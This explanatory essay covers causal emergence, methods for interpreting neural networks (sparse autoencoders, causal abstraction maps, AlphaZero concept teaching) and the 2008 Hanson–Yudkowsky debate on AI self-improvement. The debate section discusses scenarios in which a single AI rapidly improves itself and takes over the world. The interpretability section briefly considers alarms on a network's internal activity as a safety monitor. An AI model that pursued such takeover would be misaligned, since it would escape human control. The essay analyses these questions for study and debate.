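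In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues proposed a formula for comparing coarse and detailed descriptions of a system, as part of their theory of *causal emergence*. The formula uses *effective information*, which *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines as the mutual information between an experimenter's interventions and their effects, when the experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often. If the coarse description has more effective information than the detailed one, Hoel concludes that the coarse level has the stronger causal relationships.

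A system can be in one of four states, A, B, C or D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with a probability of one third each. From D, it always stays in D. An experimenter who sets each state a quarter of the time gets 0.81 bits of effective information. If we group A, B and C into a single state, the system always stays in the state it is in, and an experimenter who sets each of the two states half the time gets 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher on Hoel's measure because it leaves out the random movement inside the group.

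This seems to contradict the rule that summarising data can't add information, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection of this kind. The four states show where the extra information comes from.

| How often the experimenter sets A, B, C and D | Four states (bits) | Two groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the time each | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| a sixth each for A, B and C, and half for D | 1 | 1 |

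For any one set of interventions, the two descriptions give the same result. Hoel compares the detailed figure from the top row with the coarse figure from the bottom row, so the gain comes entirely from setting D more often.

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) replies that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation. It also reports that some individual transitions still score higher at the coarse level when states are weighted by how often they naturally occur, instead of equally as in the experiment, though the average doesn't. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares coarse descriptions to error-correcting codes, which get a message through a noisy channel by treating many signals as the same. The comparison is good, but it supports a modest reading of the theory. A code helps the sender choose signals without improving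 the channel, and the grouping similarly helps an experimenter avoid wasting effort on choosing between A, B and C.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst similarly argued that the theory concerns how we explain a system and does not reveal any new causal powers in it, according to *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research. The survey adds that no evidence favours setting all states equally often over other choices, and that researchers rarely know both the detailed dynamics and the grouping, which they need to calculate effective information. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), Hoel lists the reliance on effective information as one of two unresolved problems in the original theory, but maintains that the measure underestimates causal emergence.

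### Finding macro-variables in data

In all these examples, someone already had a coarse variable to evaluate. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), by Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt, presents a method for finding one. The method starts from the pixels of images and a behaviour that the images may influence. It groups two images together if showing either of them would make the behaviour equally likely. This is the same idea as Shalizi and Crutchfield's causal states, with P(behaviour | do(image)) in place of an ordinary forecast.

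Testing every image would take far too many experiments, so the method begins with observations. Suppose a pigeon's trainer tends to show bordered pictures when the pigeon is hungry, and a hungry pigeon pecks more at everything.

| Pictures | Pecks observed | Pecks when the experimenter picks the day at random |
|---|---|---|
| red, with border | 90% | 80% |
| red, no border | 70% | 80% |
| not red, with border | 30% | 20% |
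| not red, no border | 10% | 20% |

The observations divide the pictures into four groups. The experimenter then tests one picture from each group on randomly chosen days, finds that the border makes no difference, and merges the four groups into two, which gives the variable "red". Chalupka and colleagues' *Causal Coarsening Theorem* justifies testing only one picture per group. It shows that, barring coincidences, pictures in the same observational group also have the same effect, so experiments are needed only to merge groups.

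The method still needs some experiments, and enough observations to estimate how often each kind of picture goes with the behaviour. It also can't guarantee a simple answer. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), which extends the method to find coarse effects as well as coarse causes, notes that the resulting variables may be barely coarser than the original data. If every shade of red had a slightly different effect on the pigeon, an exact method would keep every shade separate.

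Later researchers have trained neural networks to look for causal emergence in data. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), maximising effective information alone can favour a grouping that discards nearly all the detail. Some newer work therefore also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy. The two goals can conflict. In the four-state system, grouping A, B and C gives the highest effective information, but someone who knows only that the system is in that group can't tell which of the three states it is in.

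## What an abstraction shows and hides: transparency to the people who rely on it

A model is *transparent* to a person, for a given question, if its terms let that person foresee and check its behaviour. A model can predict well, support good plans and get interventions right without being transparent to the people who use it. A railway timetable is transparent to a passenger who wants to know when the next train leaves, but nearly useless to an engineer who wants to know why the trains keep breaking down.

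People can see every detail of a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. Anyone can download GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and read all of its roughly 124 million learned numbers. But the only practical way to use those numbers to find out how the model will finish a sentence is to run it.

### Details that leak back

In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky called a software abstraction *leaky* if the details it is supposed to hide still affect the people who use it. He argued that every non-trivial abstraction leaks to some extent.

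Decimal numbers are a simple example. Most programming languages let a programmer write 0.1 as if the computer stored ordinary decimals, but it usually stores binary fractions, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004. Suppose a shop's checkout program works in pounds and accepts a payment only if the coins add up to exactly the price. It will refuse a 10p coin and a 20p coin for a 30p sweet.

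The cashier cannot explain this failure, because nothing about prices and coins accounts for it. A programmer who knows that the computer stores numbers in binary can predict it, and avoids it by counting in whole pence. Testing a few cases might not reveal the problem, because some sums come out right. Python, for example, treats 0.1 + 0.1 as exactly equal to 0.2.

Somebody usually understands the hidden workings of ordinary software, but nobody understands those of a neural network, because people design how it learns, not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers have therefore looked for ways to describe networks in terms that people can follow.

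### Predicting through named concepts

One way to build in human terms from the start is a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020. The first part of the model takes an image and estimates a value for each concept on a list that people chose beforehand. The second part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. If the model lists a bone spur that a doctor doesn't see, the doctor can correct that entry and see how the grade changes.

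The weak point is that the first part usually passes on a probability instead of a yes or no. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit, while a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. Suppose the hospital with the sickest patients uses an unusual scanner, and the two parts train together. The first part could learn to report a bone spur with probability 0.91 for X-rays from that scanner and 0.90 for similar X-rays from elsewhere, and the second could learn to raise the grade at 0.91. A doctor would read both numbers as "almost certainly a bone spur". Mahinpei and colleagues reported in 2021 that concept models can pass extra information through their named concepts.

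The leak also undermines the doctor's corrections. Changing the bone spur score from 0.91 to 0 removes the hidden information about the scanner along with the bone spur, so the change in the grade no longer shows how much the bone spur mattered.

Designers can stop this leak by passing on only a yes or no for each concept, or by training the second part on concepts that people have labelled, so that it never learns the code. But the model can then use only what the listed concepts capture, so its grades will be less accurate unless those concepts summarize the X-ray sufficiently. Adding concepts helps, provided someone knows which ones are missing.

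### Looking for the network's own features

Another approach is to derive the terms from the network's activity. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers first hoped that each would stand for one. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to describe the first network's activity as a sum of a few parts.

At each layer, GPT-2 Small represents a word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers, x. The autoencoder has a dictionary of *latents*, each with its own direction, which is also a list of 768 numbers.

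1. The encoder turns x into a strength for every latent, f, with most of the strengths equal to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of x.
3. Training adjusts both to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ × S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, and λ sets its weight. Researchers then read the passages that activate a latent most strongly and give the latent a label such as "Albert Einstein".

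If this method revealed the network's own vocabulary, dictionaries of different sizes should agree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that many improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had missed something. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. In all, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

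This favours a large dictionary, but larger dictionaries also join together things that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network sees circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. Both can reconstruct the activity perfectly, so the penalty favours the dictionary of nine. Researchers added the penalty partly to make descriptions easier to read, but here it hides what blue squares and blue circles have in common.

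Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small. They trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler ones. The latent for Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something that these parts leave out.

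Whether Einstein counts as one thing or six depends on the size of the dictionary, which the method doesn't determine. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They tested only two fairly small models, and admit they can't say which size suits which task.

A larger dictionary is more accurate but takes longer to read. The average squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, but reading every label in the largest dictionary at one minute each would take about 41 forty-hour weeks. Some of that reading might also be wasted. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Menon and colleagues in which latents matched features that people could recognise but had little effect on what the network computed.

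### When any algorithm fits

A third approach starts with a guess that a network follows the steps of a simple algorithm, and tests the guess by intervening. Under the requirement of causal consistency, changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

One task is to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The answer is Juana. A simple algorithm records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on this sentence and on one in which the giver is named first. They copy the part of the network's activity that is supposed to record the giver's position from the second run into the first. If the network works like the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is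 the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The relevant part is rarely a neat set of neurons, so researchers train a map that rearranges the network's activity into separate pieces, one for each step of the algorithm. After swapping a piece, they reverse the map to get back to ordinary activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, with no limit on the map's complexity, a perfect map exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

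Their experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm for the mango sentence achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the score came from the map. Similarly, someone who can write the dictionary after seeing both texts can "translate" a telephone directory into *Hamlet*, because the dictionary supplies the play.

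Such a dictionary is no use for the next telephone directory. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues found that their maps worked on sentences outside the training data but did badly when the names were also new. Testing a map on unfamiliar cases is therefore one practical defence.

The usual defence is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. These gave more believable results, since their scores rose during training roughly as the language model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a simple form. Linear maps, which include rotations, would miss a variable stored nonlinearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of such a variable in a pretrained large language model. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that simple forms are not always enough, and finds that even linear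 maps can combine unrelated features into a convincing imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map somewhat more flexible than a rotation made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Claims about where a network represents a variable are also fragile. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggested that the algorithm's steps took place early. The difference disappeared with flexible maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

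A perfect score on swaps is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds. It supports an explanation only if the researcher chose a simple map beforehand, and that map works on new kinds of cases but fails on a network with random weights.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

All three approaches describe the network in terms that people already have or can easily recognise. The alternative is to teach people new concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

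Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step they compared. Here z⁺ is the network's activity during the preferred continuation and z⁻ its activity during a rejected one. The dot stands for a weighted sum, which works as a score for how strongly the concept is present. Among the lists that satisfy all these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to set most weights to zero. No human label enters at this stage.

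To filter out useless results, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept. They kept a concept only if this version then chose the full program's move more often in new positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns in human games could account for those concepts as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

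Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
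| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| all | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king. Several moves later, White can get the better game by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if Black had not advanced the pawn.

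Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study is small, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons could have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, which may explain the improvement. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have tested this. The researchers ran such a comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned less from random positions than from positions chosen for a concept, but they report none for people.

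Even so, after a short lesson the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's choice nearly twice as often, so AlphaZero had probably become more transparent to them in these positions. Nobody told them what the puzzles for a concept had in common, and even the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, calling one "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

### Concepts without a word

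Pierucci and colleagues think language models may represent some things for which humans have no adequate concept. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might repeatedly find the same pattern of activity, strengthen or suppress it, and measure how the model's behaviour changes, yet be unable to say what it represents.

Part of their case is a counting argument that treats every set of a network's possible internal states as a property, in the same way that the ugly duckling theorem counts predicates. If there are infinitely many states, there are more such sets than there are finite descriptions in any language, so some properties have no description. A real network has finitely many states, but N states form 2^N sets, and most of these sets have no description much shorter than a list of their members.

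The argument is correct but proves little about language models, because it applies equally to a bottle of air. Physicists manage well without names for most sets of molecular arrangements. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these sets are arbitrary, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses a property that people can't express. Their examples are all hypothetical, including a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising chord, an exception in a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" seems a fair description of this feature, although they suggest that the model's version might be more precise.

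Their better argument is that many of the methods researchers use need someone to supply a human concept first, so they naturally find human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, for example, reports that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. This shows that the network's representations overlap with human ones, but not how much lies outside the overlap. Agreement between networks would not settle the question either, since two models could share a representation that no person understands.

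The chess study supports a middle position. Its concepts had no existing names, but people could apparently learn some of them from examples, much as they learn what a dog is without a definition. The study can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn from examples.

### Easy to check or true to the machine

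A description of a network is *faithful* if it correctly predicts what the network will do, including in unfamiliar cases and after an intervention. It is *readable* if the people who need it can work out those predictions from it in the time they have. A familiar vocabulary makes a description readable, but the network may rely on distinctions that the vocabulary lacks. Adding those distinctions makes the description more faithful, but eventually it has too many terms, or terms too strange, for anyone to use. Faithfulness and readability need not conflict, since temperature and pressure give a description of a gas in a sealed bottle that has both, but nobody has a comparably short and faithful description of a large language model.

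People who prefer familiar terms can reply that mistakes in a readable description are easier to find. A doctor can dispute "bone spur" but not latent 31,407. If the concepts leave something out, doctors will notice bad grades and designers can add what is missing. This works when an omission causes visible errors, but less well for the scanner code, which can improve the grades for years and then fail when the hospital buys a new scanner.

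People who prefer faithful terms can reply that readers improve with training, as the grandmasters did, and that some safeguards don't require anyone to read the terms. Pierucci and colleagues propose monitoring and constraining representations before anyone understands them. An engineer could set an alarm for a pattern that has often come before harmful actions. But without knowing what the pattern means, the engineer can't tell whether the alarm will work in a new situation or whether a harmless activity will set it off.

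People can sometimes use both kinds of model. A hospital could grade each X-ray with its most accurate model and with one that bases its grade only on a list of yes-or-no concepts, and ask a doctor to look whenever the two disagree. The doctor would see many of the cases in which the accurate model relied on something outside the list, but not those in which both models made the same mistake.

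## A test case: the 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about forecasting AI

People who forecast something new can't check their models against past cases, as a hospital can with its X-ray models, so their forecasts depend heavily on which past events they count as similar. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" means an AI improving itself at explosive speed.

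Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have enormous effects. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Hanson traced the difference to the abstractions each relied on.

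### Hammers and growth rates

Yudkowsky had contrasted "surface" analogies with reasoning about underlying causes. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires knowing its length, the mass of its head and how much energy goes into the recoil, but deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm requires knowing only that it is long and conducts electricity. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, which matters to someone decorating a wall but not to someone packing a toolkit.

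Hanson chose abstractions from the economics of growth to forecast machine minds. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article in IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, divides history into eras of steady growth. In the article, a "singularity" is a sudden switch to a much faster growth rate.

| Era | What grew | Time to double | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| hunting and gathering | population | about 250,000 years | 9 |
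| farming | population and output | about 900 years | 7 |
| industry | output | about 15 years | 10 so far |

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson concluded that after another such switch the world economy would double every week to a month, though his own figures give a slower rate, with a doubling every three weeks to three months. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next switch is already overdue. He also considered an earlier era, in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and from that comparison he estimated that the switch would come around 2075.

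Hanson had causal reasons for expecting machines to bring about the switch. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. Companies could copy a trained machine worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child, and computers were getting cheaper faster than the economy was growing. He expected the first such machines to be *emulations*, detailed computer models of particular human brains. But he took his figures for the size of the jump from the table, not from these reasons.

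### Where did the boundary come from?

Yudkowsky replied that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Once all four have the same label, it seems natural to expect the last to behave like the others. He wanted to know how Hanson had decided what belonged in the group.

People draw some category boundaries by noticing similarities and others by reasoning about causes. Someone who knows that hemlock has killed other people may predict that it will kill Socrates. A biochemist who has never seen anyone drink hemlock may predict the same thing because she knows that coniine, a poison in it, stops nerves from controlling muscles.

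The two predictions differ if doctors put Socrates on a ventilator. Coniine kills by paralysing the muscles that move the chest, so the biochemist can predict that the machine may keep him alive until the poison wears off. A list of earlier victims gives no reason to expect this. But the biochemist also uses an abstraction, because she treats coniine like other molecules she has studied. The example therefore supports both Hanson's view that all such reasoning uses abstractions and Yudkowsky's view that some abstractions are more reliable than others when the causes change.

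Yudkowsky found a similar problem in the hammer examples. Hanson had said that how hard a tool is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is still awkward to carry. Thinking through what causes the difficulty, for example by imagining how to fit the pin into a toolkit, shows that shape matters too.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, applied this to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in power about every 18 months. Human engineers produced the trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, whatever the old graph showed. Robert Lucas gave a similar warning about economic policy, that a pattern fails when its causes change. Yudkowsky did not say how large the speed-up would be, because he thought reasoning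 about causes in such a new situation could give only rough conclusions. Hanson thought there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series of growth eras would not continue roughly as before.

Hanson denied that his reference class was an arbitrary list. He argued that Yudkowsky's own scenario was a sudden speed-up in the growth of a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on what it knows, and that thousands of economists had spent decades testing ideas about such systems. This defends growth theory well, but the table less well. Hanson writes that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution happened. The table also contains only two jumps, and it switches from counting people to counting output. If it had counted people throughout, the fastest doubling would be from 2.5 to 5 billion, in a little under 40 years. The second jump would then be about 24-fold instead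 of 60-fold, and population growth would have slowed since.

### Testing on familiar cases first

Hanson wrote that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions. He therefore proposed testing them on familiar cases, where errors are easy to find, before applying them to remote ones. For example, companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone with doubts should test them on many similar questions whose answers would be known soon.

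Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed. Which abstractions could an observer have tested on earlier animals and then used to predict the arrival of human intelligence? Hanson admitted that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast.

This is a limit on the rule, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's position much. Even if no tested abstraction could have predicted human intelligence, an untested one wouldn't necessarily have predicted it reliably. The observer should have been less sure of any forecast. Hanson's rule is therefore better for deciding how confident to be than for deciding what to expect.

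### Several abstractions, one history

Yudkowsky also argued that passing a historical test proves less than it seems to, because several abstractions can fit the same history. He called such abstractions *underconstrained*. One of his examples was an economic model in which people form new ideas by combining three old ones. A hundred ideas can be combined in 161,700 ways and two hundred in 1,313,400, so there are soon far more possible ideas than anyone can explore. The model's predictions depend only on this surplus, so any other theory that implied one would fit the data equally well. The fit is therefore no evidence that people combine ideas in threes. The problem resembles that of "green" and "grue", which also fit all the past evidence equally well.

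*Hyperbolic growth* offers a rival of this kind to Hanson's growth eras. It uses estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, whose figures for world output Hanson also used, and lists how long each successive doubling has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the latest taking more than 20. Described this way, growth accelerated for centuries and then stopped accelerating in the late twentieth century. Someone who starts from this description will ask what stopped the acceleration and whether AI could restart it, while someone who sees two steady eras with a jump between them will look for another jump.

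Hanson's forecasts have varied with the abstraction he used. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) divided growth into a slow and a fast mode that depend on the supply of investment, and suggested that the fast mode might begin in about a century and a half. Ten years later, he counted doublings instead and got a date about 75 years earlier.

Moore's law was Yudkowsky's clearest example. The power of chips might depend on the calendar date, on how much companies invest, or on how long researchers have spent thinking. Past data can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of thinking time, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed.

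The two differ if the researchers are programs that run on the chips they design. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of research at human speed. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months.

| Doubling | Months from the start, if the calendar matters | Months from the start, if thinking time matters |
|---|---|---|
| first | 18 | 18 |
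| second | 36 | 27 |
| third | 54 | 31.5 |
| fourth | 72 | 33.75 |

The last column never reaches 36 months, however many doublings we add. In Yudkowsky's version the improvement is continuous. If t is calendar time, y is the thinking time that has passed and C is a constant, then

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

which becomes infinite when t reaches C. He didn't offer this as a forecast. Physical limits would end the growth at some point, and he had assumed that the researchers' robots and instruments would speed up along with their minds.

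Hanson objected that it is easy to get such results by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything that slows them down. He compared the argument to a start-up's business plan based on two kinds of model, one in which demand grows slowly and one in which it explodes. The start-up treats explosive growth as a serious possibility because it occurs in half of the models, even though very few companies grow that way.

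The table's result depends on leaving out how much harder research gets with each doubling. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the researchers' extra speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. This would also fit the steady historical trend if companies had doubled the amount of research with each generation of chips. If the difficulty rises more slowly than that, the explosion still happens but takes longer than in the table. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore needs a premise about how fast research gets harder, and the steady trend in chips can't justify that premise.

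### More researchers or faster ones?

Hanson had written an early paper on an economy with computer-based workers, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson answered that the simplest growth models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that extra workers can't always substitute for faster ones, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month.

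"Labour" in such a model is a macro-variable like total cholesterol, and raising it has a definite effect only if it doesn't matter which part increases. If a researcher has ten month-long tasks, each depending on the result of the one before, hiring nine more people doesn't help, but a researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish in a month. If the tasks are independent, either change works equally well. A single labour variable is therefore enough for some kinds of work, but not for research in which each discovery builds on the last.

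Yudkowsky added that anyone with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times faster, a hundred times as many researchers, or a mixture. They would choose whatever gave the fastest progress, so the effect must be at least as strong as a hundredfold speed-up. The argument is valid if everything else that research needs speeds up too. But if half of an 18-month project is spent waiting for factories and experiments, thinking a hundred times faster shortens it only to a little over nine months.

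Hanson accepted that a model could treat research labour differently. He also pointed out that a company like Intel trades its workers' speed against their pay and experience, so a model that considers only speed leaves out a lot. Yudkowsky was right that treating labour as a single quantity can mislead, but this alone doesn't show that growth would explode.

### Where they really part

Much of the exchange was about method, but three disagreements about the world remain once the misunderstandings are set aside.

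| Point | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Will past growth still be a guide when machines do the research? | more likely than not | no, because its causes will have changed |
| What makes AIs better? | mostly a large stock of content | mostly deep insights into design |
| Who benefits from an improvement? | the whole industry | mainly the AI that made it |

Hanson suspected that the second point was the main source of the dispute. He used *content* to mean a system's many small, separable features, and *architecture* to mean its few most important ones. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times better, and he thought even this was far from enough for one AI to take over the world. He had mostly seen new arrangements of a few old ideas in AI research. That is reasonable evidence about the past, but it can't rule out a large discovery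 later.

Yudkowsky's evidence came from biology. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same architecture, but humans can do far more. He inferred that modest improvements in a mind can bring huge gains in ability. Hanson thought the factor of four was far from enough to show this. The comparison also doesn't isolate the brain, since humans have language and the discoveries of earlier generations, which are closer to what Hanson calls content.

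On the third point, Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs could not easily share what they learned. He thought that even two copies of one program that each formed a concept of an apple would store it in effectively different languages. Hanson expected common standards, trade and leaks of information to spread improvements, as they had in farming and industry. Neither had much direct evidence, because in 2008 nobody had built AIs capable enough to test the claim.

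### Hanson's advice on vetting

In a later essay, Hanson's *Vet Abstractions*, he says that his main criticism of discussions about AI risk is still that people trust abstractions they have not tested enough. He suggests several tests:

- Collect examples and see which of the abstraction's claims are true of them.
- Look for patterns in the examples and see which abstractions fit.
- If the abstraction implies a symmetry, check whether the examples have it.
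- If one abstraction includes another, work through the same case with both.
- Compare what related abstractions imply about the same things.

He admits that these are only examples and that there is "no general answer", because each field has its own tests. The last two suggestions are the most useful for a new event, since they can reveal a contradiction before the event happens. Applying them to Hanson's own forecasts shows that his models from 1998 and 2008 give quite different dates. But two abstractions can agree because they share a mistake, and the other three suggestions need examples, which are scarcest when the case is new.

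Hanson also recommends listening to people who have collected abstractions from many fields over a lifetime. One reader replied that physicians before the twentieth century included many respected, widely read scholars but were still wrong about most things. This reader thought medicine improved because people checked ideas against experiments, whose results don't depend on fashion.

### What has happened since

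Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed two routes to machine intelligence, emulating brains and writing programs by hand. Hanson had guessed that emulation would come first, in two to six decades. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and today's leading AI systems came from neither route. They are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data, and they can do a great deal of skilled mental work.

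The record on content and architecture is mixed. Companies have improved their models largely by training bigger networks on more data, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But Hanson also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered millions of facts mostly by hand, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that approach. Most leading language models also share one design, the transformer, which is a good candidate for the kind of insight Yudkowsky meant. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

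Yudkowsky's prediction about generality held up well. He argued that an AI could hardly match people at work like biological research without being able to learn many other jobs, so a collection of narrow specialists was unlikely to reach human level. A single model can now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and discuss biology.

Yudkowsky did worse at predicting how improvements would spread. Several companies have built models of similar ability, and they quickly adopt one another's published methods. Engineers can even train one model on another's answers, so the two models don't need to share an internal language. So far this looks more like the industry Hanson described than like one project leaving the rest behind, although a company that kept a major advance secret could still change that.

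Yudkowsky also wrote in advance that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while it still couldn't really improve itself. Progress since about 2018 has looked a lot like this, with researchers producing one better model after another. The test isn't clean, because models are far better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so they never passed a single point we could call average. He more firmly ruled out programmers continuing to improve an AI smoothly until it was somewhat beyond the smartest humans, without any intelligence explosion, and that prediction is still open.

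The effect of AI on AI research is becoming measurable. Yudkowsky tested for strong feedback by imagining a change in the researchers' tools. If Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, he guessed, chips might take 19 months to double instead of 18, so the feedback in 2008 was weak. It is now much stronger, at least in programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, by a factor of 4. It also cites a lower estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and notes that the employees probably overestimate the benefit. Even with faster coding, researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

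The two surveys also fit more than one trend perfectly. The forecasters track the gain above normal speed, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Another twelvefold rise would make the employees 37 times as fast within seven months. If we instead track their total speed as a multiple of normal, it rose by a factor of 3.2, and another such rise would make them about 13 times as fast. The forecasters assume slower growth, with the gain doubling every five months, partly because Anthropic's newest model was unusually strong. Months earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it projected smaller speed-ups along the way.

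If Hanson is right, faster research should spread through the industry and then reach the wider economy. He has suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a rough measure of progress. If Yudkowsky is right, one AI's improvements should help it make further improvements faster than its rivals can copy them. There is no sign yet of world output doubling in months, but this isn't evidence against either man, since Hanson's dates run to about 2150 and Yudkowsky declined to give a date.
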